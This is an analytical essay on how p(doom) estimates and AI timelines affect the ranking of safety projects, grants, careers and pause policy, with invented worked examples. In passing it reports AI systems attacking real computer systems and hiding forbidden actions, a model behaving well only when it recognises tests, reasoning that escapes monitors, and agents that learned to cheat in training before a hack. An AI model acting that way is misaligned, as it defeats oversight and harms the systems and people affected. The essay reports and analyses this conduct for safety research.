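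Using a short timeline to convey urgency can also backfire when the date is right. A date such as 2027 may persuade an official to slow AI development but lead an investor to expect returns soon. Japan's 1982 AI programme spurred American spending, and Antena 3 reports that Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview when he was discussing the AI arms race with China. More recently, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Cotra notes. That threshold marks a danger in the company's safety policy, but a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Nobody has measured how much money short timelines bring in, and investors who can see AI companies' revenue may not need a forecast to convince them.

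### Are false alarms worth it?

The usual reply is that early warning is worth some false alarms, because being unprepared is much worse than preparing unnecessarily. This may not be true in every case.

Suppose a warning of AGI by 2027 has a 25% chance of being right. Preparing costs $1 billion and prevents $50 billion of harm if AGI arrives. There is a 60% chance that the government listens. The expected gain from the warning, in billions, is

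0.60 × (0.25 × 50 − 1) = 6.9

Now suppose that if AGI doesn't come by 2027 it comes later, and someone has to warn the government again. If the false alarm has cut the chance that it listens from 60% to 40%, the expected loss is

0.75 × 0.20 × (50 − 1) ≈ 7.4

and the first warning did slightly more harm than good. If the chance drops only to 50%, the loss is 3.7 and the warning was well worth giving.

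All these numbers are invented, but the $1 billion of wasted preparation hardly matters to the result. Pointing out that extinction would be far worse than $50 billion of harm doesn't help either, because a bigger disaster raises the gain and the loss almost equally. The result depends mostly on how much one missed prediction makes listeners discount the next warning, and the speaker has some influence over that. A minister who heard "one chance in four by 2027" has much less reason to feel misled in 2028 than one who heard "2027".

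Forecasters who revise in both directions probably also lose less trust, provided people notice the revisions. Headlines make this difficult because each tends to give just one new forecast year. *AI 2027* moved its forecast to a later date in 2025 and to an earlier one three times in 2026, and in both years much of the audience treated the latest change as final.

Mowshowitz thinks people who have to act before the question is settled would be planning badly if they presumed they had time beyond 2027. He also calls it a bad plan to presume that everything will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if it takes longer.

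## How an estimate changes the ranking of safety work

Someone choosing between safety projects can use P(doom) to help estimate how much a given improvement is worth, and a timeline to help judge whether a project will finish early enough to matter. The projects and values in the worked examples are invented, so the results illustrate the reasoning and don't rank real work.

### Why a very high p(doom) favours a halt

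Suppose a research project cuts the odds of catastrophe by 1%. How far the probability falls depends on where it started. For small changes,

fall in probability ≈ p(1 − p) × change in log-odds

where p is p(doom) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Cutting the odds by 1% changes the log-odds by about 0.01. At a p(doom) of 50%, the project lowers the probability by a quarter of a percentage point. At 99%, it lowers it by about a hundredth of a point.

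If a campaign to halt AI development has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and a halt would remove 90% of the risk, then the campaign lowers the probability of doom, p, by 0.001 × 0.9 × p.

| P(doom) | p(1 − p) | Research project (percentage points) | Campaign (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0045 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.086 |
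| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.089 |

The research is most valuable at a p(doom) of 50% and loses value above that, while the campaign's value keeps rising with p(doom). The campaign becomes more valuable than the research at 91%, and at 99% it is worth nine times as much.

Real positions follow this pattern fairly well. In *Book Review* (2025), a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander writes that most people in AI safety, including him, put the risk at something like 5%, 15% or 30% and look for the least bad incremental steps, such as keeping AI companies transparent and studying how AI systems come to have goals. He thinks MIRI puts it at about 95–99%. In his account, MIRI considers those steps as inadequate as a hard hat against an asteroid and wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable.

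Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Success without dignity* that we aren't stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", the S-shaped curve that relates log-odds to the chance of success. He thinks things could go many different ways, which is when extra effort does the most good. Yudkowsky has similarly written that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because the curve is steepest there.

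### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a given amount of work shifts the log-odds equally far wherever they start. One LessWrong user offered a justification. If humanity survives when alignment research reaches some threshold of quality, and our uncertainty about how good the research will be follows a particular bell-shaped curve, then an improvement of a given size shifts the log-odds by the same amount, however high the threshold is.

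Someone whose own p(doom) was 20% imagined a major breakthrough that lowered his estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The breakthrough roughly halved the odds of doom for both, from 1:4 to 1:9 for him and from 99:1 to 49:1 for Yudkowsky. They therefore agree about how much progress it represents, although the percentages make it seem otherwise. Their disagreement is about how much more progress is needed.

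Other people assume that work removes a fixed share of the risk. A commenter under *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* suggested a certain percentage reduction for each doubling of effort. Then a project that removes 1% of the risk lowers p(doom) by 0.05 percentage points at 5% and by 0.99 points at 99%, so a higher p(doom) always makes the project more valuable. The two assumptions give almost the same result at 5% but differ by a factor of 100 at 99%, so the choice between them matters mainly to people with very high estimates.

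The better assumption depends on why the risk is high. If there is one fatal problem and a project has a 1% chance of solving it, the project removes 1% of the risk. If there are ten problems and each would be fatal by itself, solving one still leaves nine that are fatal. MIRI's view seems closer to the second case, since Rob Bensinger describes today's alignment work as insufficient, not irrelevant.

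Another complication is that extra effort changes the result only if the result is close. Suppose two people both say 50%. One expects a close contest. The other thinks AI is either so hard to control that doom is 99% likely or so easy that it's 1% likely, and can't tell which. For him, the research project lowers the probability by only 0.0099 points in either case. He should value it as little as someone whose p(doom) is 99%, but no one could tell that from his answer of 50%.

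Will MacAskill, a philosopher who usually puts the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, defends incremental work in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks that if the risk is anywhere from 1% to 40%, people should try "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow AI down, because many measures help a little and some are easy. He accepts that someone could, without contradiction, put the risk at 10% and believe that only a global moratorium would lower it, but he doesn't know anyone who holds both views.

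Another commenter answered that MacAskill's easy wins aren't wins, since they probably won't bring the risk below 50%. MacAskill had asked how anyone can be so sure that more research, some of it done by AI, makes no meaningful difference even on average. I find his question harder to answer than the commenter's objection, but the two could agree on p(doom) and still disagree about the research. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* similarly argues that, among people who all expect superintelligence to be capable of taking over, mildly different stories of how it would happen lead to quite different research and policy agendas.

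### How high does p(doom) have to be?

P(doom) also affects whether AI safety deserves priority over other causes. One Effective Altruism Forum user argued that anything above roughly 0.1% is enough to put it first, given three premises:

1. No other extinction risk is as large and as neglected, taking the two together.
2. The future will be enormously valuable if humanity survives the next 100 years.
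3. AI safety work makes a significant difference to the chance of catastrophe.

He called none of these obvious, and suspected that his own p(doom) was below 0.1%. He distrusted multiplying a probability that small by the number of people who would die, because nobody can tell 0.09% from a figure several orders of magnitude smaller. But he thought that people who really believe 1% are wrong to see themselves as opponents of the doomers, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

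*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that finding out where P(doom) lies between 1% and 99% wouldn't change priorities much, because nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes each seem to carry less than a 1% existential risk. Readers objected that people don't even agree on the order of magnitude, and that the biggest risk isn't always the one where work achieves most. Nanda also used 1% in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022), and thought a risk of that size justified acting even without any special concern for future generations. One commenter replied that an important problem isn't enough without a good plan for it.

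The objection about plans matters a lot in practice. Suppose $1 billion of safety work removes a thousandth of the risk, and a donor could instead save lives through a health charity for $5,000 each. At a p(doom) of 1%, the safety work saves

8 billion × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000

lives on average, at $12,500 each, so the charity is the better choice. Safety work wins only above 2.5%. If the donor also counts future people, and expects ten of them for every person now alive, the threshold drops to about 0.2%. If the work removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a thousandth, it drops to 0.02%. The 0.1% threshold therefore rests on the second and third premises as much as on p(doom).

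Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approaches the question as an economist and gives future generations no weight. His rough formula multiplies the effectiveness of spending, the risk and the value of a life. He assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1% of its size. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk, this gives

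0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

of GDP. His fuller model, which assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, gives 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. For a 0.5% risk, it gives 8.3%. Working backwards from the same inputs, spending stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 0.25%, because even the first dollars do too little. That is above 0.1%, so anyone who prefers the lower threshold has to value future generations or believe that safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. Even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, which Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) is far more than anyone spends now.

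### Do 2% and 17% call for the same policy?

A reader of Hanania argued that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because in either case we should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

This is right about the direction of policy and, at least on the log-odds assumption, about the ranking of incremental projects. Each project's effect is multiplied by the same p(1 − p), so the best project at a p(doom) of 2% is still the best at 17%.

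How much is worth giving up to reduce the risk does depend on the estimate. A halt that removed all the risk but deprived humanity of 5% of the good it could otherwise expect, for example by delaying cures, would be worthwhile if the risk were 17% but not if it were 2%. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 0.5% to 1% almost doubles the right amount of spending.

### Two projects with an unknown deadline

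Project A takes two years and is worth 1. It might be a better test for deception in existing AI models. Project B takes eight years and is worth 3. It might be a new research field, with its own students and journals. Each pays off only if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world dramatically, arrives after the project is finished. Let the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years be

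2^(−t/m)

where *m* is the median number of years until it arrives. Multiplying each project's worth by its chance of finishing in time gives these expected values:

| Belief about AI's arrival | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 3 years | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Median of 10 years | 0.87 | 1.72 |
| Half belief in each | 0.75 | 1.10 |

With a single median, B becomes the better project at about 3.8 years.

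The last row shows how planning around one date can go wrong. Someone who gives equal weight to both possibilities has an overall median of about 5.2 years. If they plan for AI to arrive exactly then, they'll reject B because it takes eight years. But B is worth almost 50% more than A, and most of its value comes from futures in which AI arrives long after the median.

Some choices are less sensitive to timelines. A policy researcher at OpenAI argued in 2022 that most useful actions, such as improving risk assessments and getting competent people into government, make sense whether AGI is near or fairly far off. One reply was that timelines matter more for very expensive projects, because doubling the chance of AGI in the next ten years can justify doubling the budget. Timelines also matter for slow projects, since a technology that needs 30 years to take effect loses about 65% of its value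 if the median estimate for AGI is 20 years away.

### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should have "broad timelines", which spread the probability over a wide range of years, rather than short or long ones. He thinks a narrow range would be overconfident because well-informed experts disagree and many of them give wide ranges themselves. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from three years to 100. In an August 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 but that he couldn't rule out nine months.

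Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because it takes about five years to plan a book, publish it and have it influence people. He now finds that argument weaker. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for timelines.

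Slow projects can also grow to a size that nobody could reach in a hurry at the last moment. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Allan Dafoe mentioned "AI governance" to Ord ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant, and hundreds of people now work in the field.

Planning for a wide range of timelines also means planning for different circumstances. By 2035, other companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and public opinion on regulation may be very different. A plan tailored to the current heads of AI companies could be useless by then, even if it is completed on time.

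Ord wants people to hedge against AI arriving early, when they are least prepared. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much. One critic agreed with him about broad timelines but disagreed that the safety community hedges too much. In his view, researchers who study problems other than alignment rarely ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon.

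B is uncomfortable to choose even when it's the better plan, because in the half-and-half case it has a 63% chance of finishing too late, compared with 25% for A. Someone who mainly wants to avoid finishing too late will choose A. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing the plan with the least regret over the one with the most impact as a common mistake.

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts give early arrival a much higher probability than Ord does. With a median of one year, A is worth 0.25 and B only 0.01. But someone who splits their belief evenly between that and a ten-year median should still choose B, which is then worth 0.87 to A's 0.56. Ord's argument therefore still holds for anyone who thinks a late arrival is about as likely as an early one.

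### Extra weight for short timelines

The main reply to Ord is that probability isn't everything. Work may also have more leverage, meaning that it changes the outcome more, if AI arrives soon. In the half-and-half example, A comes out ahead if work in the three-year future counts more than about 5.4 times as much as work in the ten-year one:

(1.72 − 0.87) ÷ (0.63 − 0.47) ≈ 5.4

(The division uses unrounded values.) Someone more confident in the three-year median needs less leverage. Someone who gives it 60% needs a weight of only 3.6, and someone above 84% needs no extra weight.

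One AI safety researcher who made this reply gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thought most people should focus on short timelines because, if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will still resemble the one they know, and the danger will be greater. He also finds it easier to think practically about the near future. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that people who prepare for an early arrival can change plans if it doesn't come, but they may get no second chance if they prepare for a late one and AI comes early.

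One commenter guessed that safety work becomes ten times less valuable for each decade that AI's arrival is delayed. He thought neglect alone would account for a factor of 20, partly offset by the problem becoming twice as tractable. Another guessed three to five times. If the value falls steadily by a factor of three per decade, A beats B by 0.31 to 0.20 in the half-and-half case. The two break even at a factor of only about 1.7 per decade. A steady decline hurts B more than a single weight on the three-year future does, because much of B's value comes from cases where AI arrives decades from now.

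So the choice between A and B depends heavily on a discount that people have mostly guessed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, examines the reasons behind such guesses. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Taylor and MacAskill accept that AI takeover is more neglected and more likely if automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035. But preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, and they estimate that this future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case, mainly because a more sudden transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Work aimed at the 2027 case would therefore have to cut takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to match work that cuts it by one point in the 2035 case. They also say that they could easily have reached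 a different ranking on another day.

The AI timeline a person should plan around depends on what they have to offer. Experienced researchers who can start now should probably focus on the short end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders on the long end, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars quickly and well. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover should look more than ten years ahead.

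### Where p(doom) and timelines meet

Safety work can achieve more in the less dangerous scenario. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI arrives early and 2% if it arrives late. If the effect of work is proportional to p(1 − p), the same work achieves about eight times as much in the early case (0.16 against 0.0196). For a second person, who puts the chances at 99% and 90%, it achieves about nine times as much in the late case (0.09 against 0.0099), although both people agree that an early arrival is more dangerous.

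If p(doom) is low, most of the danger lies in AI arriving unusually early, so safety work should focus on that case. Delaney calls this "firefighting". If p(doom) is very high, most of the hope lies in AI arriving late, and he calls focusing on that case "playing to your outs". He thinks the reasons for focusing on short timelines are somewhat stronger overall, and tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Scott Alexander's timeline, that would be between 2027 and 2034.

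Parts of this dispute are factual. Delaney would like to see a count of how much safety work now aims at each period, which would help check Ord's suspicion that the community already leans towards short timelines. People could also track how fast the field grows. Forethought reports past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community, which would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3 in a decade. Such growth gives recruiters a reason to focus on long timelines, since their recruits can recruit others, but it gives researchers a reason to focus on short ones, since they would later be part of a much larger crowd.

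It would also help to know how well work aimed at one period carries over to another. The researcher who favoured short timelines expects his kind of work to remain useful if AI arrives late, and to do little harm. A critic disagreed, because AI companies use the same belief in short timelines to justify speeding up development. A deception test built for 2028 may still be useful in 2040, but a company that sped up AI because it expected someone else to get there first can't undo that if the timeline was wrong.

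## Which work has gained and which has lost

A p(doom) or timeline estimate can change which safety work looks best without changing what anyone does. The strongest evidence that these estimates have influenced where people work and where money goes comes from people who published the reasons for their decisions. Much of the other evidence is people's recollections of what they heard.

### Interpretability and the next 18 months

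Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to work mainly on a long-term plan to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

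Lindsey gives two reasons for doing this, and both concern AI systems that already exist. A team with short timelines might well do this, but someone who expected AGI in 2060 could also accept both reasons. The first is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and somebody has to find out why. The second is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor it by reading that reasoning may miss more.

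Lindsey calls 6 to 18 months the "medium term", which suggests that the team expects AI to change quickly. Other companies may plan over similar periods. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes an AI conference in Berkeley where a friend at a major lab had just heard a rival's alignment plan. The friend said the plan was basically the same as their own lab's, and that everyone had a plan for the next 14 months but nobody had a reasonable one after that. This is one anonymous remark, and the companies may stop at 14 months simply because they don't know what to do next.

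Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year before Lindsey's announcement, and the team did mention timelines. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says AGI within two to five years is likely enough that the team particularly values work that would be useful within that time. The team also wants quick feedback on its research, and would want it even if AGI were 20 years away. It thinks either reason is enough to justify some of its new approach, so longer timelines might not have changed the approach much.

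The old approach had also disappointed them. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into what researchers hope are separate concepts. Lindsey's team later tried a simpler method on an important problem. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The team compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts, used the difference to find a pattern that went with noticing a test, and subtracted it. The rate went back up to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and a result like that might lead a researcher to change plans whatever their timeline.

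Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a wider disappointment. Teams that mapped the concepts in the same AI got different results, and using the maps to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

The long-term plan still has defenders. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that better ways of measuring progress could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports some encouraging news from October 2026. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in another early model in 2023. After working with modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda doubts that this can guarantee a complete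 picture, since a harmless-looking neuron could do something different in combination with others.

If Cammarata's approach works on today's much larger models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will have moved people off the problem just as it was getting easier. Moving them wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake, because AI tools seem to have done much of the work, and someone who expects those tools to keep improving quickly has a reason to leave slow projects until later.

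### Staff and grants

Anthropic has also moved staff to safety work from other parts of the company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others.

Dario Amodei said Anthropic had raised its safety and security standards, and that no incident had prompted the change. He had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025, so that figure doesn't explain why the staff moved over a year later. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out a few weeks before the move and may have mattered more.

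At MIRI, p(doom) is more clearly connected to the work. MIRI spent years on alignment research and now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. One LessWrong user calls this giving up on alignment, and objects that alignment research is the only organised effort to make the outcome good for people if nobody stops the race. But the change fits its leaders' p(doom), which is high enough that even a long-shot campaign makes more sense than further research.

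The evidence that timelines affect grants is much weaker. Another LessWrong user has talked to more than five funders in and around the community about human intelligence enhancement, such as using genetics to make people smarter. As the user remembers it, they all said this work didn't matter because timelines were short.

Suppose enhanced children need 25 years to grow up and learn enough to help. If the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived halves every three years, they have about a 0.3% chance of being ready in time, and the funders are right to turn the idea down. If it halves every ten years, their chance of being ready is about 18%, which is low but high enough to matter.

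The user who reported this disagreed with the funders and was quoting them from memory. The funders may also have had other objections, such as the ethics of the idea, and found it easier to blame timelines. A written grant policy that named a date would be much better evidence. But if the report is accurate, a field has lost support because of a forecast. The user mainly complains that most people, including funders, absorb their timelines from those around them, so the funders' answers may not be independent.

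### Careers

In October 2026, Marketplace, an American business news programme, reported on a picnic in a San Francisco park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A couple of dozen people came to talk about slowing AI down, and everyone the reporter spoke to was changing their plans or speeding them up. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and taken a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, that paid a third as much.

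Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, had doubts about doing a PhD. If she started in 2027 and took five years, she would finish in 2032. That is well after the AI Futures Project now expects AI to outperform the best human researchers, but two years before Scott Alexander's median for AGI. So her decision could depend on whose timeline she believes. She doesn't seem to need a high p(doom) to be worried, though. She said there were plenty of reasons to slow down "without even talking about the end of the world".

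Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, has changed how he crosses the road. He now walks out while cars are still coming, because he thinks it's worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit to save ten seconds. If being hit means losing the rest of his life, he breaks even when he has

10 × 100,000,000 = 1 billion seconds

left to live, or about 32 years. With 50 years left, he would lose 16 seconds on average to save ten. With ten years left, he would lose only about three. His reasoning is therefore consistent with a short timeline and a high p(doom), although one in 100 million sounds optimistic for someone walking in front of moving cars.

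People who spend a Sunday discussing how to slow AI down aren't typical of people who work on AI, let alone of students. People who had heard the same forecasts and carried on with a PhD were less likely to attend. Khoriaty's decision is better evidence than Gunasekaran's doubts because it meant giving up a lot of money.

*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reproduces Robert O'Callahan's announcement that he had resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He thought AI was already progressing too fast. His statement shows that worry about the pace can end a career in AI development, but he didn't give a p(doom) or a year, so it doesn't show that either figure led him to resign.

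Mowshowitz also advises in *AI #194* having a fallback in case 2027 passes uneventfully. Khoriaty's plan fits that advice, since Khoriaty can probably go back to software engineering. Gunasekaran could ask a university to hold her place for a year, but Callender's way of crossing the road is harder to reverse.

### Pausing and pacing

High p(doom)s and near dates give people a reason to support slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project describes its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

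Whether a ten-year delay is worth it depends heavily on p(doom). About 60 million people die every year, so 600 million would die during the delay, or 7.5% of the world's population. To be as generous as possible to the case for speed, suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and count only people alive today. If *p* is p(doom) without the delay and *q* is p(doom) with it, the delay breaks even when

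0.925 × (1 − q) = 1 − p

| P(doom) without the delay | What the delay must lower it to |
|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible, since even 0% isn't enough |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 50% | 46% |

On these assumptions, nobody with a p(doom) below 7.5% should want the delay, while someone at 50% should want it even if it removes less than a tenth of the risk. Superintelligence surely wouldn't end death overnight, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

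The near date gives governments a reason to start now, but it can also make the plan harder to carry out. The AI Futures Project now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. If that is right, China and the United States have a stronger reason to negotiate than in the scenario, but less time to do it.

Short timelines also weaken the case for policies that take a long time to work. At the Berkeley conference, one debater wanted to pace AI mainly by making companies liable for harm and having them insure against it. Pariser thought insurance could help but would take too long to create the necessary incentives by itself. Legal risk took more than 15 years to catch up with social media companies, and insurers need time to adjust their prices. A law or a temporary ban could take effect sooner. Congressman Ro Khanna called for a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement at the conference,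 and Amodei wants legislation that would limit it and control the pace of AI development.

Lawmakers have started asking about timelines. After Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came to a meeting that Nate Soares had planned with one, and they asked, among other things, "How much time do we have?" But many voters want AI to slow down for a more ordinary reason, which is that they expect it to cause job losses. In polling reproduced in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while 80% thought it at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Support for a pause may therefore owe less to p(doom) than people in AI safety tend to assume.

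### Has resilience lost out?

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction warnings have harmed other AI safety work by drawing attention away from better-established dangers. In their "big tent" essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they complain that people treat these warnings either as true or as a cynical trick. They think the warnings are sincere but wrong. They want much more spending on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and recover from them.

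Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of underspending is pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments have ignored most of the recommendations expert panels have made since 2009, and even after Covid they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar neglect in cybersecurity, where hardly anyone studies how one failure could spread through the whole internet.

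They then compare two news stories from 2026. The AI agents' hacks, which came to light over the summer, made a few headlines. Coxon's resignation got orders of magnitude more attention, although the hacks had actually happened and extinction was only a forecast. They think this is because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is easy to feel strongly about.

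The comparison shows that p(doom) attracts attention, but not that it takes attention away from resilience. Governments were neglecting pandemic preparation long before most people had heard of p(doom), and several proposed causes of this neglect don't depend on anyone's p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think the main one is that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that the US government is slow, and that politicians find it easier to justify restricting AI companies than changing how the rest of society works.

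Resilience also has wealthy and influential supporters. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Even spread over a decade, that is a substantial sum compared with the roughly $8–16 billion a year it would cost to prepare the world for pandemics at $1–2 a head. It is less clear how much will go to the work Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, because the more than 50 experts ITPro asked couldn't entirely agree on what "AI resilience" meant. People interested in AGI evidently recommend resilience too, since the think tank RAND (2026) proposed it as the central goal of AI policy in a paper from its centre on the geopolitics of AGI.

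In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They have founded a research organisation that will work partly on resilience, and they want alignment to be one part of a broad set of defences. The disagreement is about how to divide resources among kinds of work, but nobody in the dispute has counted how much money or staff time each kind gets.

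AI safety advocates have had the opposite fear. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they have long worried that talking about jobs and surveillance could cause extinction to drop out of proposed laws. So both sides have feared that the other's concerns would use up the public's attention. Transformer suggests that everyday concerns could instead get politicians to listen to warnings about extinction. The reverse may also happen, if politicians who come to a meeting because of Coxon then agree to spend money on cybersecurity.

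Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the policies a high p(doom) leads to. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. This is an important objection to a pause, but its weight depends on how likely AI is to turn out that way. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to give a probability, and anyone deciding on a pause will need at least a rough one.

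### Specific pathways

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental predictions of doom, think people should look at how a catastrophe would happen. They say extinction is the wrong standard, and cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. An AI that started such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, but that risk would add nothing to a p(doom) that counts only extinction.

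They also explain the Hugging Face hack step by step. During training, OpenAI's agents had sometimes cheated undetected and been rewarded for it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, switched off its usual safeguards and kept them in a badly secured test environment. This account is much more useful than a p(doom) to someone who wants to prevent the next hack, because it shows several things to fix.

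The writers conclude that worrying about misalignment has diverted attention from how people might misuse AI. Their own example doesn't support this very well, because an agent that learns to cheat when training rewards cheating is a standard example of misalignment, which alignment researchers try to prevent. The writers' approach also helps only with pathways that someone can already describe. People with a high p(doom) often worry most about what a system far more capable than its designers would do, and they can't describe that step by step.

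Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for poor pandemic preparation can also support the people they criticise. If voters don't reward protection against disasters they have never experienced, they won't reward protection against superintelligence either, so some people need to keep talking about the danger. That doesn't settle whether those people should get most of the attention.

Some work is useful whoever is right about P(doom) and timelines. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which hinders human hackers as well as anyone trying to steal a dangerous model. Some interpretability researchers argue that their work would help even someone who wants a pause, because good evidence about what went wrong in a smaller incident helps people respond to it properly.

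### Numbers that suit the work

People's choice of work can also influence their p(doom). A campaigner for an AI pause made this accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that many people in AI safety are libertarians who think governments shouldn't restrict a technology just because it does a lot of harm. According to the campaigner, they can support restrictions on AI only if it is uniquely dangerous, and this pushes their p(doom) above 90%. The campaigner thinks a 5% chance of catastrophe is plenty to justify a pause, and so doesn't need a higher figure.

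A reader who had spent several years around AI safety didn't recognise this description. In their experience, people commonly say that even a 1%, 5% or 10% risk would justify taking AI very seriously. The reader searched for a few minutes and found nobody who thought 10–25% was too low to act on. The campaigner gave no example either, so the accusation rests mostly on impression.

The campaigner's own p(doom) for the worst outcomes was around 20–40% in 2023 and later rose to about 60%. The campaigner attributed some of the rise to progress in AI and to politics, but most of it to a year of feeling scared and powerless every day. A job can apparently raise someone's p(doom) through fear, even if they don't need a higher number to justify anything.

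People who build AI have reasons to prefer certain beliefs. Amodei writes that with the right choices, companies can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to take this position because it's the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI while setting a good example for its rivals. A p(doom) of 25% also suits the head of such a company, because it makes careful companies seem necessary and leaves room for them to succeed. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and Amodei may have founded Anthropic because he already believed something like it.

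One Effective Altruism Forum user thinks bias alone doesn't easily explain why alignment researchers are pessimistic. People who already find AI dangerous are more likely to enter the field, but the user says they also become more pessimistic the longer they work in it. If they were wrong, the user would expect many to change their minds as they heard the arguments for optimism.

This overlooks people who change their minds and leave. Suppose 100 researchers start at 30%. After five years, half have risen to 50% and half have fallen to 10%, so the average is still 30%. If 40 of the optimists then move to other jobs, the average among the 60 who remain is

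((50 × 50%) + (10 × 10%)) ÷ 60 ≈ 43%

Experience now appears to make people in the field more pessimistic, although the original group is no more pessimistic on average than it was at the start. A fellowship such as Pivotal's could check for this by asking all its fellows, including those who have since left AI safety, for their p(doom) when they arrive and again five years later.

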